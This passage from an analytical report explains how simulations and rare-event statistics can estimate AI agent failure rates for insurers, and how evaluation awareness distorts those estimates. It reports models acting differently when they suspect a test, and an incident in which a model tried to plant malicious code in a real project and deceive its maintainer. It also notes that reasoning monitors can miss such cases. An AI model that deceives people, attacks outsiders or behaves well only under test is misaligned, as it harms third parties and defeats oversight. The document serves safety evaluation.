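The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its failure rates were also close to those in real use.

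A simulator can produce convincing transcripts and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose one payment in 5,000 hits a timeout that can lead the example agent to pay twice. A simulator that always confirmed the payment immediately would look realistic for the other 4,999 but would miss the cause of the losses. Williams and colleagues included the original conversation partly because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original conversation helps less when the new agent takes a different route from the old one and issues commands that nobody has issued before.

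OpenAI has since used tool simulation for two more releases. It forecast that GPT-5.6 would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6, it saw increases similar in size to those it had forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. Because the counts are small, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, even if the simulation is perfect. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6, which might matter more to an insurer worried about data theft than the overall improvement.

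In both releases, a newer judge mistook the simulated version for the real one about 42 per cent of the time, so it told them apart slightly better than chance. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety among customers.

### What outside assessors can do with public data

The best conversations to replay are private and held by the developer. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified the better of two models 64 per cent of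 the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. They also tried withholding the model's private reasoning from the grader, since outsiders usually cannot see it. The average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one kind of misconduct, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

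These results can give an outsider a rough idea of which failures are common in a chatbot, but they are not good enough for agents. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting. An assessor of the example agent would learn far more from the company's payment records, which the company could share without OpenAI's permission.

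Public data allow comparisons between developers, who can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll admit that both methods may just be measuring the models' general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A different judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

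### Similar tests by other companies

The bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before deploying them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes batches of 100 simulated conversations that take less than ten minutes and have revealed agents failing to use their tools properly. The bank uses these simulations to find faults quickly, but still bases deployment decisions on results from real customers. The simulation returns made-up responses whenever a tool would change something, so it doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects, where duplicate payments often start.

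Anthropic has replayed real sessions in which its coding agent did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. According to *Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of the company's published account, Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive act and let a model continue from there. In sessions that came from Claude Opus 4.6, that model acted destructively again about 40 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so about 15 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic chose sessions that had already gone wrong, an insurer can't estimate a year's failures by multiplying the number of tasks by 15 per cent. It would also need to know how often ordinary work leads to such a situation.

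## How many simulated runs a rare failure requires

Before release, the developer of the example agent ran 1 million simulated tasks and saw no severe failure. This result puts an upper bound on the rate of severe failures, but the bound is high.

### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of a severe failure, and no run affects another. The probability that all *n* runs are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest *p* at which a clean result would still have a 5 per cent chance:

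(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1 million clean runs, the severe failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. The agent carries out 10 million tasks a year and each severe failure costs $50 million, so the bounds are:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate | Severe failures a year | Expected loss a year |
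|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | $1.5 billion |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 | $150 million |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.3 | $15 million |
| 1.5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 0.02 | $1 million |

Bounding the expected loss at $1 million therefore takes about 1.5 billion runs without a failure, which is 150 years of the agent's real work. If each run cost one cent, the test would cost $15 million.

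These bounds are upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it. A million runs would produce no failures 99 per cent of the time if the true rate were one in 100 million, and 90 per cent of the time if it were one in 10 million. A failure-free result therefore hardly helps an insurer tell whether the expected loss is $5 million a year or $50 million.

A single severe failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. The developer would then need about 2.4 billion runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same $1 million claim. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the agent is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero.

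Limiting the damage from each failure, for example with a $100,000 daily limit at the company's bank, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Each severe failure would cost one five-hundredth as much, so 3 million clean runs would be enough, provided the tester also showed that the limit works.

### Why near-duplicate runs count for less

The correction for variants of the same invoice also applies to the rule of three, and it can be large. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 responses from each model but only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 responses were independent and none were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 3,000. But if the prompt alone determined whether the model failed, the other 99 responses to each prompt would add no information, and the bound would be 3 ÷ 90, or one in 30.

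Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had 309 harmful requests reworded in 25 ways each, without any attempt to trick the model. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to the original wording about twice in 10,000 attempts, but to the most dangerous rewording 45 per cent of the time. A tester who ran the original wording 1,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

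Even a wide range of prompts needs repeated runs. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when they sampled one answer to each, but 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. The example agent's million runs should therefore include many different suppliers, invoice layouts and fraudulent messages, with repeated runs of the most dangerous cases.

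### The same problem in self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied this problem for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*, a RAND report. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. They concluded that proving reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens to hundreds of years. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the most that any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles.

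Estimating the rate of a more common event takes less driving. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop inferred from RAND's figures that comparing crash rates would take only about 1 million miles. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. The example agent's tester could likewise count small fraudulent payments instead of $50 million ones. But a low rate of small frauds is evidence about large ones only if both have the same causes.

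Kalra and Paddock also treated a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. A researcher in a later discussion on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, had worked with colleagues to calculate instead how much safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence in a design. This is more realistic, since nobody builds a car without precautions. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. An insurer who accepts fewer runs because an agent is well designed therefore needs separate evidence about the design.

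Simulated tasks cost far less than road miles, and a developer can run many at once. But deployed models are also used much more heavily than any one test might suggest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

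The more useful change since 2016 is that testers can get more information from each run. A road test records only whether the car crashed, but a language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, including those it doesn't choose. Researchers can use those probabilities to study failures they rarely or never see.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the test and then gives each of them less weight. If p(x) is the probability of case *x* in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then:

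failure rate = average over all test runs of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × F(x)

F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one real invoice in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction from a fraudster, and one such instruction in 10,000 leads to a $50 million loss. The severe failure rate is then one in 100 million invoices. The tester puts a hidden instruction in half of the simulated invoices, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In a million runs, 500,000 contain the instruction and about 50 fail. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 100 million, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 5 billion runs to produce about 50 failures.

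The figure of one invoice in 10,000 has to come from outside the simulation. If fraudsters actually send ten times as many hidden instructions, the estimate is ten times too low. Importance sampling also improves the estimate for known dangers by leaving fewer runs to test for unknown ones. If the 500,000 runs without a hidden instruction are all clean, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 6 severe failures per million by routes the tester didn't think of, such as an email from a supplier's hijacked account. That is up to 60 a year, twice the limit from the original million runs.

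A language model's failure can depend on an unusual input, on chance in the model's reply, or on both. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied unusual inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed three very small models random text of eight kinds, such as computer code and Spanish words, and asked how often a model's top choice for the next word would be a particular target. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs per model for each kind of text, and chose targets with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. The best estimates came from importance sampling that searched for inputs that made the target more likely.

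Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need an example of the failure. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because some failures may be extremely hard to find, and importance sampling is likely to fail when its search finds none.

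Angell and colleagues studied how a model's replies to a fixed input vary by chance. They altered the model's internal activity so that it answered harmful requests more readily, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The altered model must be able to give every answer the original could, since weighting cannot correct for an answer that never appears. The tester also needs access to the model's internal parameters, which developers of commercial models rarely give insurers.

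Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model to make the rare event more likely. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. For a one-in-a-billion event, ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to achieve a relative standard error of 10 per cent.

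These results come from small models writing short texts, and the rare event was the appearance of a particular word fragment. The researchers chose such cases so that they could check the answer. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. For the example agent, an error within that range could turn an expected loss of $5 million into anything from $0.3 million to $80 million.

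A retrained model may also learn one easy route to a failure and miss the others. The estimate then looks stable but is too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stability check cannot detect a route that never appears in the sample. They also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for rare outputs by making small changes to existing ones. That method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

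### Splitting a rare failure into stages

A tester can also divide a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common, and multiply their probabilities:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The example agent's severe failure might have four stages:

| Stage | Chance, once the previous stages have happened |
|---|---|
| A fraudster's message reaches the agent | 1 in 10,000 |
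| The agent obeys it | 1 in 100 |
| The agent prepares a $50 million payment | 1 in 10 |
| The payment passes the company's checks | 1 in 10 |

The product is one in 100 million. The company can take the first figure from its own records. For each of the others, the tester saves the simulation just after the previous stage happens and runs it onwards 10,000 times. Stages two, three and four should produce about 100, 1,000 and 1,000 successes for the fraudster. At best, these 30,000 runs put the combined rate within about 20 per cent of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 10 billion runs for the same precision. But the third stage starts from only about 100 cases in which the agent obeyed, so its 10,000 runs include many near-duplicates and the real precision is worse.

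Each stage has to start from a fair sample of the cases that got through the previous one. Suppose the tester instead measures the company's checks on ordinary fraudulent payments and finds that they stop nine in ten. A message that fools the agent may also come with convincing paperwork. If the checks stop only half of those payments, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The calculation also leaves out any failure that skips a stage.

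Liu and colleagues apply splitting while a model is writing. Their program keeps a fixed number of partly written answers, each with a share of the total probability. At intervals, it copies the answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the shares so that the total stays the same. For example, if it splits an answer with a 1 per cent share into ten copies, each copy gets 0.1 per cent.

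The estimate is right on average no matter how the program chooses what to copy, but poor choices make it erratic. For a toxic story ending that occurred about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped the answers at random was less than a fifth as efficient.

An insurer might still prefer splitting, because its runs remain useful if the policy's definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after the runs were complete. Importance sampling had concentrated on the original definition, and estimates from its reused runs were about 60 per cent too low under the widest one. Most of the splitting estimates were off by no more than about 2 per cent.

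In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried splitting on Wu and Hilton's test. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no failures and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of failure. Splitting was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Customers may object to a method that overestimates risk, since it could raise their premiums, but an insurer may prefer one because an estimate of zero might lead it to charge nothing for a risk that the search merely failed to find.

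### Extrapolating from the most extreme results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from near misses. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model shows the dangerous behaviour, and convert it to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(s) be the share of queries that score above *s*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a straight line at high scores:

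ln S(s) = a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They forecast that one query in *n* will score above −(ln n + b) ÷ a.

A simplified example shows what this means in practice. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test invoices has a one-in-10⁶ chance of making the agent obey a hidden instruction, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line assumption, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of invoices:

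| Invoices | Chance of failure on the most dangerous invoice |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Running each of the 1,000 test invoices once would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet according to the forecast, the agent would often fail on some invoices.

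Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider set of tests of the highest probability, 72 per cent were that close and 34 per cent were too low. That accuracy is useful to a developer who wants an early warning, but a tenfold error could ruin an insurer. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of queries measured, so forecasting from 1,000 invoices to the agent's 10 million a year, a factor of 10,000, would go beyond their evidence.

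Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst results among the rest fairly well.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured scores and that the test contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that real prompts can violate these assumptions. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a kind of prompt is too rare to appear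 in the test but common enough to appear in use, the line describes only the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A predictable model would be easier to insure, but the insurer should choose the test inputs, since the developer has trained the model to do well on this measurement.

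### Failures the simulation cannot produce

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A deployment simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias. This could work if past conversations include the kind that leads to the failure. But they accept that even this would be insufficient if the failure comes from a new ability that past conversations never bring out.

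More runs don't help if the simulation cannot produce the failure. If the simulated payment system rejects every payment over $1 million, the example agent can't lose $50 million in it, and even a billion clean runs are no evidence about the severe failure. A tester can check for this problem by scripting the agent to send $50 million to a fraudster and seeing whether the simulator responds as the real payment system would.

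Simulation coverage is the share of situations met in real use that the simulation includes. If *c* is that share, then:

real failure rate = c × (rate in included situations) + (1 − c) × (rate in missing situations)

Suppose coverage is 99.9 per cent, so the simulation omits the situations that arise in 10,000 of the agent's tasks each year. If one in 10,000 of those tasks ends in a severe failure, the company should expect one such failure a year, at a cost of $50 million, even if billions of clean runs have shown that the agent is almost perfectly safe in the situations the simulation includes. To keep the expected annual loss from omitted situations below $1 million, coverage would have to exceed 99.998 per cent.

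A rule developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good can help estimate what share of future tasks will be of a kind the simulation lacks. Suppose the simulation draws on 100,000 real tasks, and the tester sorts them into kinds. If 100 kinds appear exactly once, then about 0.1 per cent of future tasks will be of a missing kind. The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks, and it assumes that next year's tasks come from the same mix as last year's. That assumption fails for a fraud that nobody has yet invented, so insurers have to rely on imagined scenarios for such cases.

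## Checking that the system behaves the same outside the test

An AI system takes in information about its surroundings, so it may recognise a test and behave differently in it than in use. If it does, even a billion test runs without a failure would be evidence of little beyond how it behaves in tests. Hurricanes and bridges don't pose this problem, because a hurricane does the same damage whether or not anyone has modelled it, and a bridge responds to a test load as it would to the same load from traffic.

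Regulators have faced this problem with a simpler product, the diesel car. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, which more laboratory tests would not have revealed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

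### Recognition, belief and behaviour

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, and simulation awareness is its recognition that its surroundings are artificial. One can occur without the other, just as a driving test takes place on real roads and a pilot in a flight simulator may only be practising. Either can raise or lower the measured failure rate, but only if it changes how the system acts.

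| What the example agent concludes | What it may do | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is testing how careful it is | Check a doubtful invoice more thoroughly than usual | Too low |
| The money isn't real | Pay a doubtful invoice, since nobody can lose by it | Too high |
| The tester wants the invoice paid | Pay it despite signs of fraud | Too high |
| Any of these | Act as it would in real use | Unaffected |

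"Concludes" and "believes" are shorthand here. Researchers can see what a model writes and does, and can measure its internal activity, but they can't observe a belief directly.

The size of the error depends on how often the agent recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. In the example agent's million simulated tasks, the developer counted 20 duplicate payments, or 2 per 100,000. Suppose the agent recognised 60 per cent of those tasks as tests, and made 1 duplicate payment per 100,000 in them and 3.5 per 100,000 in the rest:

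0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2 per 100,000

If the agent rarely mistakes a real invoice for a test, its real failure rate will be close to 3.5 per 100,000, and the expected ordinary loss will be $1.75 million a year instead of $1 million. The effect on the severe failure could be worse. If the agent would never send $50 million to a fraudster in a run it recognised as a test, only 400,000 of the million clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on the rate rises from 3 in a million to 7.5 in a million.

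### How easily models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues, who forecast ChatGPT's failures by replaying past conversations, also measured how much those replays looked like tests. They collected records of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, which included mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to provoke misconduct. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and classified it as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

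This measures what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it detects while working. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend). Such remarks appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of the records from alignment tests and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Reasoning about how overseers would judge the answer, which the team calls "metagaming", appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

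A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could therefore pass nearly every traditional test and still misbehave in about 19 of 20 real conversations. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 does this, but the figures show that it can distinguish traditional tests from real conversations well enough to do so. They are also a good reason to test models by replaying real tasks. However, Williams and colleagues mostly measured replays of ordinary chats, and an agent that works for hours in an artificial environment has many more chances to notice something odd.

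### Whether recognition changes behaviour

How well a model detects a test is only loosely connected to whether it changes its behaviour in response, at least in smaller models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, 24 of the models did better than chance. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would pick out the test about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people. Much of this ability depended on format. On a second set of prompts, where some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 62 per cent.

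Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18 per cent of the requests in their original wording, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Assuring an agent that "this is real" therefore does not recreate real use, because it had much the same effect as announcing a grader. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. But only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect.

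The team then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. The models that were best at sorting conversations were the least swayed by framing. A developer that reports its agent is bad at detecting tests has therefore not shown that the agent behaves the same way inside and outside the test. These models are much weaker than those most insurers will be asked about, so the general point is more useful than the percentages.

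*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six newer models as robot controllers. Each of the eleven tasks paired a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot is told to mix the contents of two bottles, which hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the dangerous action in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open models also acted dangerously less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

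Simulations would underestimate the danger in real use if suspicion caused the whole difference, but the type of episode may explain part of it. Models voiced suspicion in 19 per cent of episodes that called for a single answer and only 6 per cent of those in which they controlled the robot step by step, and the single-answer episodes were safer anyway. Suspicion also didn't always make DeepSeek careful. In one episode it wrote in its reasoning that the scene was a simulated test and that "the eval probably wants the pour done", then poured the bleach into the acid.

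SayDo's main result shows that behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. Across all six models, the rate of dangerous actions was 14 per cent when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, and 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated robot arm. The whole increase came from the three open models, including DeepSeek, whose rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent. Asking the example agent whether it would pay a suspicious invoice may likewise reveal little about what it does once it has access to the payment system.

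### The UK incident of July 2026

In July 2026 a model treated real people as if they were part of a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access, so the models could reach the outside world without having to escape. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

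During that run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", or invented characters in the exercise. AISI said in August that it could not be certain how far the model took the situation to be fictional. Either possibility is bad for an insurer, because a model that mistook real people for invented ones could make the same mistake in a customer's system. If it didn't make that mistake, its account of its surroundings is a poor guide to what it will do.

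### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the most serious run, starting just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The AISI researchers added up to 16 clues to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating its tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

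Once it had about four clues, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 clues, it gave that answer even more often but still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often continued under conditions in which they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

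Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems after its instructions wrongly said it had no internet access. Researchers replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan and added signs that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

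Neither set of replays gives a failure rate for new tasks, because both start partway through a run that had already gone wrong. Anthropic's researchers found that this starting point strongly affects the results. A reminder of which systems the model could touch stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

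Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less.

In more than half of their runs, most of the models raised the possibility that internet services, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, were simulated, but they often said at one point that the services were real and at another that they weren't. All the services were simulated, yet every model except Astra said more often that they were real than that they were simulated. It is therefore hard to dismiss these models' attacks as play-acting.

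Astra's attack rate of 32 per cent may be too high, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Some of the low rates may be too low. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the newer Anthropic models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests.

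Astra's results also show how much a model's ranking depends on the simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attacks by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra showed about half as much serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6. Both results could be right, since the tasks were different and AISI had switched off the filters. An insurer who saw only the coding result might have charged less to cover Astra in a job where it was the more dangerous model.

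A developer may argue that failures in a simulation shouldn't count if the agent said its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to still treat such failures as important evidence, because models also make these statements in real use. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for the company's internal traffic. At that rate, the example agent would treat 76,000 real payments a year as simulated. The cautious approach is to count every failure in full and give less weight to clean runs in which the agent recognised a test.

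### Checks an assessor can ask for

Comparing the simulation with real use is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. The developer runs one detector over simulated and real records, reports how often it labels each as a test, and compares the agent's failure rates in the two sets. If the detector flags 60 per cent of the example agent's simulated payments and 5 per cent of its real ones, the developer should fix the simulation before running it again. But a newly released agent has no real records to compare, and a newer model may detect clues that the detector misses. The comparison also works only for common failures, since matching rates of duplicate payments don't show whether the agent would behave the same way in simulation and real use when a fraudster tries to steal $50 million.

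Before release, an assessor can instead ask the developer to vary how realistic the test is. The agent handles the same invoices twice, once with obviously invented suppliers and round amounts and once with details copied from real records. If the failure rate changes, the agent's behaviour depends on clues that will be absent or different in real use. Nayan and colleagues also recommend repeating some identical prompts to measure how much results vary by chance. In their study, compliance with identical harmless prompts differed by an average of only 0.14 percentage points.

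For rare failures, this check needs many runs. If the true rates were 2 and 3.5 per 100,000, a million runs of each version would produce about 20 and 35 failures, which is only just enough to rule out chance. An unchanged rate could also mean that the agent could tell that both versions were tests. In the replays of Mythos 5, realistic details changed what it said far more than what it did, so the assessor should compare actions, not the agent's answers about whether the situation seems real.

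Records of an agent's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test when its actions don't, but they are easy to over-interpret. In July, Anthropic explained its incidents by saying that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. Between the two statements, its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from one incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real about 1 per cent of the time. An automated monitor that read this reasoning would have missed the incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

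Reasoning records may not be available. In SayDo, the open models returned their full reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries, and the GPT models mostly returned no reasoning. Alt found no sign of evaluation awareness in the Claude summaries, but there may have been none or the summaries may have left it out. An assessor should ask for the full reasoning and treat its absence as missing evidence rather than a good result.

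Measurements of a model's internal activity don't depend on what it writes. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to that activity, to distinguish tests from real use. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions, one model's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. Probes could still separate them almost perfectly, so the information was still inside the model even though its answers no longer reflected it.

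A probe can't show whether the model uses that information. Researchers can test this by "steering" the model, which means adding a pattern associated with real use or with tests to its internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Steering it towards real use lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards a test raised the rate by the same amount, while random patterns had no such effect. This is the opposite of what Volkswagen's software did, so an assessor shouldn't assume that an agent always behaves better when it recognises a test.

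Both methods require access to the model's internal workings, and even then the results are hard to interpret. One tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5 describes internal activity in sentences that sometimes contain fabrications. Anthropic's researchers still put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

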